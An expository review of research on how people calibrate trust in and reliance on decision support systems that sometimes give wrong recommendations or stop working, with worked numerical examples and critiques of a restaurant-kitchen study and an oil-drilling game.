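# How people perform and adjust their trust when decision support recommends wrong actions or stops working

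## Decision support that fails and how reliance on it is measured

A beginner works in a restaurant kitchen with software that recommends every step, such as chopping the tomato, moving the salmon to the stove or starting the broth. Out of 100 recommendations, 85 are right and 15 are wrong. The beginner can follow each one or do something else, but has too little experience to tell which are wrong.

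A decision support system, or recommender for short, recommends an action or an answer while a person makes the final choice. Much of the research has dealt with systems for experts, such as oncologists diagnosing cancer. Designers now also build them for novices, who lack the task knowledge to judge reliably whether a recommendation is right. *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (Das, Kim and Chernova, 2022) mentions an app that guides dental students through the treatment of dental injuries and a tool that helps people without financial training invest in shares.

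A recommender can fail by recommending a wrong action or by being unavailable, because it is offline, has broken down or has no answer to the question. A system with either weakness is non-robust. When users lose the recommender after working with it for a while, because it fails or an experimenter removes it, researchers can observe the effects of withdrawal. These effects depend on how much of the task the users learned while they had the recommender.

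Users notice at once when the system is down because the screen is empty, but they can miss a wrong recommendation because it appears in the same place and wording as a right one. For example, "chop the tomato" reads the same whether the tomato is due now or in half an hour. Some designs add a subgoal-based explanation, which states the intermediate goal that the action serves ("chop the tomato for the salad") and at least gives the user something to check. Users may not recognise the error from the result either, since a late meal can have many causes, unless they receive outcome feedback, which shows them the right answer or the result afterwards. Professionals also miss faults that give no obvious sign. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, describe how the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted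 off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

### Trust, reliance and two ways of getting them right

Trust is an attitude, the user's belief or feeling about how dependable the recommender is, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the user follows the recommendation or overrides it. Lee and See separate the two using a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. A cook who trusts the software may have no time to read it. Another, such as a novice, may distrust it but follow it anyway because they have no better idea. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, therefore hold that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

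A trust rating is weak evidence about behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies with behavioural measures of reliance, 20 of which used lay users or crowd workers. They warn that people can report high trust in a system that happens to agree with them, whether or not they rely on it at the right moments. Stated intentions differ from both trust ratings and behaviour. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared two interfaces for industrial decisions. It measured "intended reliance", the participants' stated willingness to use the system for later decisions, and did not count how many recommendations they accepted.

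Calibration is how closely a user's trust, or how often they follow recommendations overall, matches the recommender's accuracy. If the software is right about 85% of the time, a cook who thinks so is well calibrated. A cook who thinks it is never wrong shows what Lee and See call overtrust, and one who expects it to be wrong half the time shows what they call distrust.

Discrimination is the ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones case by case. A user can be well calibrated without it, knowing that 15 in 100 recommendations are wrong but not which ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if a recommender is right in 66.7% of cases and people follow it in 66.7% of cases, their final accuracy can be anywhere between 33.3% and 100%, depending on which third they override. Lee and See use a related term,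 resolution, for how finely trust tracks differences in a system's capability. Resolution is broader than discrimination, since a user's trust could rise and fall correctly with the general quality of a system while the user still misses individual errors.

### Four outcomes

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the user follows or overrides it. That gives four outcomes.

| | User follows | User overrides |
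|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Right followed: the user takes the best action | Right overridden (underreliance): the user gives up the best action |
| Recommendation is wrong | Wrong followed (overreliance): the user takes a wrong action | Wrong overridden: the user takes the best action only if they can find it |

Automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it, increases the number of wrong recommendations that people follow. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that the same person would accept from a human, increases the number of right recommendations that people override. The counts in the table are not enough to establish either tendency. A beginner with no alternative in mind will follow wrong recommendations without any bias, and the psychological causes of overreliance need separate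 evidence. Automation bias also includes omissions, where an automated aid fails to flag a problem and the user overlooks it. The table excludes these because there was no recommendation to follow.

When a user follows a recommendation, it can be unclear whether they relied on it, because they might have chosen the same action unaided. To address this, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people decide alone first, then see the advice and have a chance to revise. Experimenters can then look only at cases where the first answer and the advice conflict, and measure how often people switch from a wrong answer to right advice and how often they keep a right answer against wrong advice. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions contain no unaided first attempt, and that people may anchor on a guess once they have made it. Step-by-step guidance, for example,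 allows no unaided first attempt, because the recommendation is already on the screen when the user starts to think.

### An invented example with 100 steps

In an invented example, a task has 100 steps, each with exactly one best action. The recommender recommends that action at 85 steps and a different one at the other 15. The 85% accuracy comes from the restaurant game in Das and colleagues' experiment. They chose it after finding accuracy rates of 75% to 95% in earlier work on various applications.

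The user follows 90% of the 85 right recommendations and so takes the best action in 76.5 steps. They override the other 8.5 and miss the best action each time, because each step has only one. They also reject 30% of the 15 wrong recommendations, or 4.5, and find the best action themselves in 40% of those cases, which adds 1.8 steps. In total they take the best action in 78.3 steps, compared with 85 for someone who follows every recommendation.

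Even if this user avoided all 15 wrong recommendations, they would gain 6 best steps from them and finish with 82.5, still short of 85. To reach 85, they would have to follow about 93% of the right recommendations if they avoided every wrong one, and about 98% at their actual rate of avoidance.

| User | Share of all recommendations followed | Right followed | Wrong overridden | Best steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
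| Follows everything | 100% | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| The user in the example | 87% | 76.5 | 4.5 | 78.3 |
| The same user, avoiding every wrong recommendation | 76.5% | 76.5 | 15 | 82.5 |
| Overrides 15% at random | 85% | 72.25 | 2.25 | 73.15 |
| Overrides exactly the wrong ones | 85% | 85 | 15 | 91 |

Overriding a right recommendation loses a whole best step, while overriding a wrong one gains 0.4 of a step on average, so the user must override 2.5 wrong recommendations to offset each right one overridden. This user overrides about one wrong recommendation for every two right ones. Spotting errors therefore helps only if the user rejects few right recommendations and can find a better action when the recommendation is wrong.

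The last two users in the table both follow 85% of the recommendations of a system that is 85% accurate, so their behaviour is perfectly calibrated, yet they finish almost 18 steps apart. The one who overrides at random would do better to follow every recommendation. The same is true of any novice who cannot tell correct recommendations from wrong ones and whose own choices are worse than the recommender's.

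Many experiments offer only two options, which makes overriding more effective. Rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one, so the 40% success rate after overriding a wrong recommendation becomes 100%. Schoeffer and colleagues study only such choices, so they can define final accuracy as the share of decisions in which a person follows a right recommendation or overrides a wrong one. They also derive a minimum share of recommendations to follow, equal to twice the recommender's accuracy minus 100%. A person who follows fewer must do worse than the recommender alone, however well they choose which to follow. For a recommender that is 85% accurate, the minimum is 70%. In the invented example, where a good alternative is harder to find, it rises to 79%. With two options, the example's user would reach 81 best steps, and if they never followed a wrong recommendation, they would need to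 follow only about 82% of the right ones to match the recommender. A two-option experiment can thus overstate how much the same skill at spotting errors would help in a kitchen.

People can do worse by overriding advice than by always following it, even when they have only two options. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice that was right in 75% of cases. The participants had some experience of buying or assessing used cars but were not dealers. They overrode right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they were correct about 64% of the time, 11 points less than if they had always followed the advice.

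The same experiment illustrates why final accuracy cannot stand in for discrimination. Accuracy was 61.8% among people who saw only the overall advice and 66.9% among people who saw the most detailed display, which gave separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications and an explanation for each. People with the detailed display followed right advice more often (77.4% of the time against 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). They were more willing to agree with the advice, and because it was mostly right, this raised their accuracy. Still, 16 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis reported final accuracy.

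### Too much reliance or too little

Overreliance, as the four-outcome table defines it, is a property of single decisions. Some authors apply the word to a person's overall behaviour, and whether someone over-relies then depends on the criterion used. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* gives three signs of excessive reliance. The first is that users accept more recommendations than the system's accuracy warrants. The second is that they accept wrong suggestions more readily than right ones. The third is that they accept wrong suggestions where they would have been right alone more readily than right suggestions where they would have been wrong alone. The user in the invented example relies slightly too much by the first criterion, accepting 87% of recommendations from a system that is 85% accurate. They do not rely too much by the second, since they follow 70% of wrong recommendations and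 90% of right ones. Applying the third requires knowing what the user would have decided unaided.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that the usual ways of judging reliance can contradict each other. A person who does worse with a recommender than the recommender would do alone seems to follow it too little. Yet researchers often find that most of the loss comes from wrong recommendations that people accepted, which suggests that they follow it too much. The invented user shows both patterns. Of their 21.7 failed steps, 10.5 came from following wrong recommendations, 8.5 from overriding right ones, and 2.7 from replacing wrong ones with another poor action. Following wrong recommendations is the most common error, but eliminating it would add only 4.2 best steps, because this user seldom finds the better action, while accepting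 every right recommendation would add 8.5.

Guo and colleagues propose splitting the loss by source by comparing the person with two ideal decision-makers. Both use all the available information, but the second must follow the recommender exactly as often as the person did. The difference between the two ideals is the loss from relying too much or too little overall, and the difference between the second ideal and the person is the loss from poor discrimination. We can roughly apply this to the invented user by assuming an ideal who always knows which recommendations are wrong, which is a more generous standard than Guo and colleagues' ideal, who knows only the probabilities. Our ideal reaches 91 best steps when free to override as often as is useful, and 90.2 when limited to the user's 13 overrides. The user therefore loses 0.8 of a step through their overall rate of following and 11.9 steps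 by overriding in the wrong places.

These calculations all count every step equally, but in a kitchen one mistake may waste a minute and another may lose a whole order. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that following 14 of the 15 wrong recommendations wastes a minute each and following the last wastes an hour. Someone who follows every recommendation loses 74 minutes. Another user overrides nine right recommendations, losing a minute each time, and follows every wrong one except the worst, where they find the best action. They take 77 best steps, eight fewer than the first user, but lose only 23 minutes. This is why Guo and colleagues measure losses in payoffs, and why Das and colleagues recorded how late the meals went out as well as which recommendations people followed.

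## Why theory expects novices to follow wrong advice

A novice who wants to know how far to trust a recommender can compare its recommendations with their own opinions and count how often the two agree. For questions with two possible answers, a short formula gives the worth of this evidence. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, use it for advice from other people, and it applies equally to software. Suppose the user is right with probability h and the recommender with probability a. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the questions that defeat the user are no harder than the rest for the recommender. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

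Probability of agreement = ha + (1 − h)(1 − a)

For a user who is right 80% of the time, agreement ranges from 0.2 with a recommender that is always wrong to 0.8 with one that is always right. For a user who is guessing (h = 0.5), agreement is 0.5 regardless of the recommender's accuracy (a). A novice who is guessing therefore can't learn how accurate the recommender is from how often they agree with it, however long they use it.

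A user whose accuracy is only slightly above chance learns slowly from agreeing or disagreeing with a recommender. When there are two options, a user who is right 80% of the time agrees with an 85%-accurate recommender in 71% of cases and with a 60%-accurate one in 56%. For a user who is right 60% of the time, the figures are 57% and 52%. For the gap to reach two standard errors, a common yardstick for ruling out chance, the better user needs about 40 decisions and the weaker one about 400. Beginners learn more easily in tasks with more options. For example, a cook who picks the best of five actions half the time is well above chance and does learn something from agreement.

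Judging advice by how often they agree with it can also make users too sceptical. Pescetelli and Yeung point out that people who do this will underrate a good adviser unless they are always right themselves. The user who is 60% accurate would agree with the 85% accurate recommender 57% of the time, and so would judge it 57% accurate.

Users learn more from a recommender's agreement if they know which of their own answers are reliable. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people give agreement more weight when they feel sure of their answer. A user could reach 60% accuracy by knowing one answer in five and guessing the rest. On the questions they know, the recommender agrees with them as often as it is right, so they could learn as much about its accuracy from about 13 of those questions, or 65 questions in all, as from the 400. This fails if users are confident in wrong answers. Lu and Yin (2021),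 in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked people to predict whether speed daters wanted to meet again, and identified questions that most people answered wrongly with high confidence.

The user's and the recommender's errors may not be independent either. If each is right on 80% of two-option questions, independent errors produce 68% agreement. If they make the same errors, they always agree, and the recommender looks perfect to the user. If they never err on the same question, they agree only 60% of the time, even though the recommender could correct all of the user's mistakes. Lu and Yin warn that people may rely too much on models that share their biases and too little on models that complement them.

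Without useful evidence, novices rely on what they already believed. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants estimated how many of 12 trivia questions they and either another person or an AI system would answer correctly. With no information about performance, they expected other people to do somewhat better than themselves and AI to do much better.

Anyone who holds this belief has good reason to follow every recommendation. When a user and a recommender disagree on a two-option question and their errors are independent, the recommender is more likely to be right if its accuracy exceeds the user's chance of being right. Even a user who is 80% sure should defer to a recommender with 85% accuracy, because the recommender is right in 59% of such disagreements. A novice who is guessing should defer every time, and will therefore follow every wrong recommendation.

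### What outcome feedback adds

Even a novice who is guessing can learn from outcome feedback how accurate the recommender is. A standard model of this learning represents the user's belief as a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over all possible accuracy rates. *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021) explains the distribution's two parameters as the successes and failures that the user expected at the start. Beta(9,1) describes someone who behaves as if they had already seen nine right recommendations and one wrong one. Each success the user then sees adds one to the first parameter, and each failure adds one to the second. Expected accuracy is the first parameter divided by the sum of the two.

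The table shows what happens if the first outcomes a user sees are all errors. The weak prior, Beta(1.6,0.4), has a mean of 0.80 but only as much weight as two past recommendations.

| Errors revealed | Expected accuracy, strong prior Beta(9,1) | Expected accuracy, weak prior Beta(1.6,0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.27 |

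Most of the final gap comes from the strength of the prior, not its mean. A strong prior that also started at 0.80, Beta(8,2), would end at 0.57. On two-option questions, a novice who would otherwise guess should still follow the advice after four errors if they hold the strong prior, but should stop after two if they hold the weak one. With five possible actions, even a novice with the weak prior should still follow it after four errors, because the recommended action has a 27% chance of being right and each of the other four has about 18%.

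This calculation assumes that the recommender's accuracy is constant, that one error does not make another more likely, that users see the true outcome every time, and that successes and failures count equally. The last assumption may not hold for real users. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) gives failures more weight because earlier studies found that bad experiences usually change trust more than good ones. In one of its illustrations, a failure counts two and a half times as much as a success. With that ratio, trust in a recommender that is right 85% of the time would settle at about 69%, which would encourage underreliance.

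The user's skill may also affect trust. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) hypothesises that a system's failure lowers trust more when the user can do the task, and that its success raises trust more when the user fails at the task. If so, novices would trust the same system more than skilled users do.

Outside experiments, users often don't see clearly how a recommendation turned out. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates users who learn whether an answer was right only if they verify it, and who otherwise form a less precise and overly favorable impression. Suppose a cook notices one error in three and counts the other errors as successes. A recommender that is right 85% of the time will then appear to be right 95% of the time, and more experience will make the cook more confident in the wrong figure.

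### Learning when the system fails

Feedback about overall accuracy improves calibration, but users cannot tell from it which recommendation to reject. For that they need a mental model of the system's errors, meaning beliefs about when it fails. Citing earlier research, Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022) note in *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* that users judge accuracy more easily when errors are consistent and a simple boundary separates them from right answers.

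Suppose the kitchen software is wrong on every fish step and right on all others. After some feedback, a novice could learn to distrust it on fish without learning to cook fish. If the errors are random across dishes, there is no such rule to learn. A loose pattern may not help either. If 30 of the 100 steps involve fish and the software is wrong on half of them, a cook who overrides all 30 rejects 15 wrong recommendations and 15 right ones. If the cook finds a better action for 40% of the wrong ones, as in the earlier example, six steps improve and 15 get worse.

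### The effort of checking

A user who could spot an error still has to decide whether to look for it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) treats overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking a recommendation, or of doing the task themselves, against the benefit of a right answer. If an explanation takes as much work to check as the problem takes to solve, people have little reason to use it. On this account, people should follow fewer wrong recommendations when explanations are easier to check or right answers earn more. Explanations should also help most on hard tasks, because they save the most work there compared with solving the problem alone.

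Novices gain less than experts from the same effort spent checking recommendations. In Biswas's model, checking a wrong answer helps only if the user detects the error and then solves the task, and a beginner is unlikely to do either. The invented user in the 100-step example gained 1.8 best steps by rejecting wrong recommendations but lost 8.5 by rejecting right ones, so their checking would do harm even if it took no effort. An expert with a 90% chance of detecting an error and a 90% chance of then solving the task would gain about 12 best steps by rejecting wrong recommendations.

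Counting how often people accept wrong advice can exaggerate how badly they are deciding. When the AI in Biswas's simulation was poor, overreliance was about four times as high on hard tasks as on easy ones. But the simulated users did only moderately worse than they would have with the best available choice, because they would have done badly alone too.

### Missing messages and rare errors

Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which the user follows a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which the user overlooks a problem that the system failed to flag. A user can question a wrong recommendation, but if a cooking assistant gives no alert when the salmon starts to burn, the cook has to be watching the stove to notice.

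Attention matters especially for errors of omission. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) attributes complacency to manual tasks competing with the automated one for the operator's attention. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission, which suggests that the two have partly separate causes. An experiment whose only planted errors are wrong recommendations cannot measure how often users would miss a silent failure.

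Theory also predicts that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Suppose something looks odd to the user in 60% of wrong recommendations and in 10% of right ones. If 15% of recommendations are wrong, an odd-looking one has a 51% chance of being wrong. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is 6%, so a sensible user will usually dismiss the oddity. Users also have less reason to check when errors are rare, because fewer checks find an error. A more accurate system can still cause less harm in total, because missing the only error in 100 steps may be less harmful than missing half of 15 errors.

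People's attention also fades. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about operators of automated industrial plants, cites research showing that even highly motivated people can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour if little happens on it. Operators also stop monitoring effectively after a long period of acceptable performance. Bainbridge rejects adding artificial failures to keep them alert, because they would then distrust the system. The first failure after a long run of correct operation should therefore be especially hard to catch. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues) designed its comparison of wrong and missing advice around that first failure.

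### When the recommender is gone

Bainbridge's main argument is that automation leaves operators less prepared to take over when they have to. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave people the rest, including emergencies, but operators then lose the practice that would prepare them for emergencies. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly expert operator may overcorrect like a beginner, making the plant oscillate around its target. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also develops only through use and feedback, and people retrieve it less easily if they seldom need it. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more than their usual skill after losing some of it. Bainbridge calls this an irony, which *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) explains as a solution that makes a problem worse.

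Bainbridge's examples mostly concern people who once ran the plant by hand. She notes that early automated systems depended on their manual skills, which later generations could not be expected to have. Novices with a recommender resemble those later generations, since they start with little skill and may never develop it. Bainbridge also argues that people following a computer's advice as they act get no practice in thinking for themselves and react more slowly than people who work out the sequence of actions alone.

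Skilled people can also struggle after a takeover, because they have lost track of the current situation. Researchers use the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for both this loss of awareness and the loss of skill. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act at once doesn't have that time. The problem should be milder with decision support than with full automation, since a cook who carries out each recommendation has handled the food and seen which pans are in use. The cook may still not know what the software would have recommended next.

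A rival prediction is that following recommendations is a form of guided practice. The cook sees a situation, takes an action that is usually right and observes the result, while a beginner working alone may spend the same time repeating mistakes. Bainbridge's premise that knowledge grows through use and feedback is also compatible with this prediction if users think about why each action fits. If they copy without thinking, they may learn little and may memorise the wrong recommendations along with the right ones. A subgoal-based explanation could help by giving them a reason that also applies to the next dish.

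### Predictions that experiments can separate

Several of these mechanisms lead novices to follow wrong recommendations, but they predict different responses when an experimenter changes the conditions.

| Change | Prediction | Rival prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Provide outcome feedback | If users lack information, their reliance follows accuracy more closely | If agreement already tells them enough, little changes |
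| Pay more for right answers | If effort holds users back, they follow fewer wrong recommendations | If they lack the knowledge to check, they follow just as many |
| Give errors a simple pattern, with the same accuracy and feedback | If users form a mental model of the errors, discrimination improves | If they track only overall accuracy, discrimination stays the same |
| Make errors rarer | If expectations and attention matter, users miss a larger share | If they judge each recommendation only on its content, the share stays the same |
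| Remove the recommender | If following advice gives no practice, former users do worse than people who practised alone | If it works as guided practice, they do better |

The last test should compare former users with people who spent the same time on the task unaided, because former users might outperform people with no practice even if the recommender had slowed their learning. Users who lose the recommender halfway through a meal may struggle because they have lost track of the orders, and should recover once they catch up. If they also struggle at the start of a new meal, it is more likely that they never learned the task.

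## Experiments with multi-step tasks

In a multi-step task, each action changes what the user can usefully do next. A wrong recommendation may do no visible harm for several minutes, and a user who follows it can often still recover. Such tasks are worth studying because most real guidance systems work under these conditions, but both users and researchers have trouble tracing a poor result to the recommendation that caused it.

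### The restaurant game

Das and colleagues asked novices to run a simulated restaurant kitchen. The player moves a chef between five stations (gathering, cutting, cooking, plating and delivering) and has to deliver several meals, each with its own due time. Every action takes a fixed amount of time. The game blocks impossible actions, such as serving an uncooked steak, but players can still take possible actions in a bad order. Much of the skill is in choosing which meal to work on and finding something useful to do while food is cooking.

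The recommendations came from Temporal Fast Downward, a planning program. It started from the current state of the kitchen and searched for a sequence of actions that would deliver every meal and keep lateness low. An on-screen character, Manager Molly, presented the next action in the plan. If the player did something else, the program made a new plan from the kitchen's new state, so players could reject one recommendation and still get useful ones afterwards.

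To make Molly sometimes recommend the wrong action, the researchers replaced the right action with a random one from a randomly chosen later meal. If a salad was due first, for example, Molly might recommend finishing the broth for the soup. The player would have to do this eventually, so the recommendation did not look absurd, but doing it now delayed the salad.

The paper gives Molly's accuracy as 85%, but its printed formula would make Molly wrong 85% of the time. In the formula, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and uses the corrupted plan whenever the number is no higher than p, which the researchers set to 0.85. The error is probably in the formula, because the 85% accuracy appears twice in the text and fits the results. In one game, players with the sometimes-wrong Molly were less late than players with no help, which would be strange if most of the recommendations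 were wrong.

The first version of the study compared five groups of 15 people, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. One group never had a recommender. The other four had either an always-right or a sometimes-wrong Molly, with or without subgoal-based explanations. A later version added two groups that received another kind of explanation, for a total of seven groups and 105 players.

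Everyone played five games, starting with a tutorial (one burrito) and a practice round (a sandwich and a hot dog). They then played two test games of three meals each, Italian Bistro and Asian Fusion, in random order. The last game also had three meals, but nobody had a recommender. A game ended when the player had delivered everything or used up 80 units of time.

For the test games, the researchers calculated the share of right recommendations that players followed and the share of wrong ones they avoided. Players could avoid a wrong recommendation by doing anything else, even something that was also a poor choice. For the test games and the unsupported game, the researchers also calculated total lateness by subtracting each meal's due time from its delivery time and adding up the results.

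### Three ways to present the same step

The three formats differ in how much they reveal about the reason for an action.

| Format | What the player sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recommendation | The action alone | Chop the tomato. |
| Causal-link explanation | The action and a later action that it makes possible | Chop the tomato so that you can plate it. |
| Subgoal-based explanation | The action and the meal it serves | Chop the tomato for the salad meal. |

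Causal-link explanations come from earlier research on explaining plans. Planning programs track which actions create the conditions that later actions need, and a causal-link explanation describes one of these connections in words. The researchers defined each meal as a subgoal in advance. To produce a subgoal explanation, the software looked up which meal an action belonged to and filled in a sentence template, which required no extra reasoning.

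In a separate test, 20 people watched 25 short videos of the chef at work and chose the format they preferred for understanding the chef's next action. They preferred subgoals to causal links, and causal links to plain recommendations. All the actions in the videos were correct, so the test could not show whether the formats help people catch errors.

### What the restaurant players did

Among players with the sometimes-wrong Molly, the group that saw subgoals and the group that saw plain recommendations followed right recommendations at similarly high rates. The subgoal group avoided more of the wrong ones, but the difference was statistically significant only in the Asian Fusion game (p = 0.001). The difference in that game was large, roughly 1.4 standard deviations when calculated from the published test. The subgoal explanations therefore seem to have helped players of that game tell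 right advice from wrong, since players rejected more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice.

Each player contributed little evidence to this result. The researchers limited plans to 35 actions, so even in the longest plans, 15% wrong recommendations came to about five. If a player saw five wrong recommendations in a game, a single lucky choice changed the share of them that the player avoided by 20 percentage points.

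The lateness results depend heavily on which groups one compares. The table lists the significant differences reported for the five original groups.

| Comparison | Two games with support | Final game without support |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoals from the always-right Molly, against never supported | Subgoal group less late in both | None reported |
| Subgoals from the always-right Molly, against plain recommendations from the sometimes-wrong one | Subgoal group less late in both | Subgoal group less late |
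| Subgoals from the sometimes-wrong Molly, against plain recommendations from the same Molly | None reported | Subgoal group less late |
| Plain recommendations from the sometimes-wrong Molly, against never supported | Plain group less late in Asian Fusion | None reported |

Das and colleagues conclude from the supported games that explanations improve performance. But the significant comparisons in those games do not isolate the effect of the explanations, because the best group had both subgoals and perfect advice, and the group it beat had neither. Comparing groups with equally accurate recommenders would show what the subgoals contributed, and the paper reports no significant difference in lateness between such groups while they had support. Players with subgoals may have avoided more errors without finishing much earlier because the errors were mild. For example, someone who finishes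 the broth too soon loses some time on the salad but has less to do for the soup.

The evidence for subgoals is stronger in the unsupported game. Among players who had used the sometimes-wrong Molly, those who had seen subgoals were less late than those who had seen plain recommendations (p = 0.04), and the two groups differed only in the explanation. So the subgoals seem to have better prepared players to work alone, even though some of the advice had been wrong.

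The paper reports no test of either subgoal group against the players who never had support and practised alone for the same four games. That comparison matters most for understanding the effects of withdrawing support. Both subgoal groups were less late on average than the never-supported players, but without a significant difference, subgoals may have taught players more than unaided practice would have, or plain and sometimes wrong recommendations may have taught them less. Other experiments that took help away make the second explanation plausible. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles were slower afterwards than people who had not, and *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) raises the same concern about Othello players who only asked for the next move.

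With 15 people per group, the study could easily miss a real difference. The researchers compared every pair of groups using a Tukey test, which requires stronger evidence the more groups there are. With five groups, two groups had to differ by about one standard deviation for the difference to be significant. The two differences in the unsupported game barely reached significance, with t values (the difference divided by its standard error) of 2.83 and 2.87 against a threshold of about 2.8.

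The later version reports the same two t values with the same degrees of freedom, although it has seven groups. A Tukey test across seven groups would raise the significance threshold to about 3.0, and both differences would fall just short. The later version also says the subgoal groups learned the task better than the causal-link groups. Their average lateness was lower, but the only significant differences it reports for the unsupported game are still the two comparisons with plain, sometimes wrong recommendations.

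### Did the meal's name give the error away?

Every planted error was an action for the wrong meal, and every subgoal-based explanation named the meal, so the explanations always revealed the part of the recommendation that was wrong. For example, suppose the salad is due first and Molly recommends chopping a tomato that belongs to the pasta. A player who reads only "chop the tomato" may well assume that it is for the salad, while a player who also reads the subgoal-based explanation learns that it is for the pasta and can spot the error by checking the due times.

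A causal-link explanation would not help here. Chopping the pasta tomato makes it possible to plate it, so the stated reason is true whether or not this is the right time to chop it. If subgoals do help more than causal links in this game, the meal's name alone could explain the difference, even if players gain no deeper understanding.

The explanation would not reveal other kinds of error. For example, Molly might tell the player to watch the salad chicken cook when they could be chopping the salad tomato. This advice would be wrong even though it served the right meal, and the explanation might make matters worse by assuring the player that the action served the most urgent meal. A fairer test would include both kinds of error at the same rate and measure whether subgoals help with each. In the terms of the theory, Das and colleagues gave the errors a simple pattern and then gave one group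 the information needed to see it. Giving users such information is useful when designers know the system's usual mistakes, but the experiment provides little evidence about errors that nobody foresaw.

The same doubt affects the unsupported game. Its players had to choose the order in which to prepare three new meals, and those who had seen a meal's name beside every recommendation had in effect watched Molly work through earlier meals. They could have learned to finish the urgent meal first, which is a real skill in this game, without learning anything else about running the kitchen. It remains unclear whether subgoals would teach as much in a task where the order is obvious and the technique is hard.

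Before the test games, the researchers also told the players that Molly might make poor suggestions and made identifying these one of their goals. Someone using a cooking app at home is not given this task. Every group with a recommender received the warning, so it cannot explain the difference between them. But it probably made players check suggestions more overall, and subgoals can only help people who read them critically.

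The study did not measure trust. Players who avoided more errors may have trusted Molly less, or they may have trusted her just as much but judged each recommendation better. Players followed right advice at similar rates, which favours the second explanation but does not show what they believed.

### Drilling for oil with a result after every click

Solans and colleagues built a game in which players see the result of each decision at once, whereas players in the restaurant learn how late a meal is only when it goes out. Players drill for oil by clicking on cells in a 32 by 32 map, and each cell's yield appears after the click. Neighbouring cells hold similar amounts of oil. Players lose points for drilling in forest but not in desert. Each player had 25 clicks on each of three maps, one easy, one medium and one hard.

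The recommender was a simple statistical model trained on 20 random test drills. At high accuracy, it recommended a random cell from those it predicted to be in the top fifth. For medium and low accuracy, the researchers shifted the recommended cell by a random distance, usually short for medium accuracy and longer for low. The experiment had 435 players, and a control group of 27 played without support.

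Scores are points per click, with a maximum of 100. On its own, the recommender would have scored a median of 33 at low accuracy, 48 at medium and 74 at high. Players who used it had medians of 70, 75 and 77. From low to high accuracy, the recommender's median rose by 41 points but the players' rose by only seven, mainly because players did well even when its advice was bad. The three medians for unaided players in the next table average 69, so players with the low-accuracy recommender did about as well as those with none.

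| Map | Players without support | Players with support, all accuracy levels | High-accuracy recommender alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 88 | 69 |
| Medium | 66 | 71 | 65 |
| Hard | 61 | 62 | 60 |

Support improved scores significantly on all three maps, though by only one point on the hard one. Solans and colleagues stress that people alone did better than even the best recommender, and that people with support did better still. The first comparison is less secure than it seems because the medians reported for the high-accuracy recommender are inconsistent. They are 69, 65 and 60 on the three maps but 74 overall, and an overall median cannot exceed the highest median of its parts. Either the paper calculated the two sets of figures differently or one of them is wrong.

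Players did better with support but were slower. They needed 55 seconds per map with it and 37 without, an increase of about 50%, or 0.7 seconds per click. This delay hardly matters in a game, but a cook with several pans on the stove might notice it.

### What the immediate result contributes

Players in the oil game see how good a recommendation was as soon as they follow it. Typical yields are 33 for a poor recommender and 74 for a good one, so a few attempts should be enough to tell them apart. A novice who can judge a recommender only by its agreement may need hundreds of attempts.

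Players in the oil game also learn about the map from the yield. Because neighbouring cells are similar, finding one rich cell helps them choose where to click next, with or without advice. Their average median score was 69 on the map they played first and 79 on the one they played third, so they were novices for only a minute or two. After that, unlike the beginner in the kitchen, they had good alternatives to a bad recommendation, because they could go back to a rich area they had already found.

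However, players see the yield only of the cell they drilled, so if they override the recommendation, they never see what the recommended cell would have produced. A player who gives up on the recommender after one bad result has little chance to discover that it usually does better.

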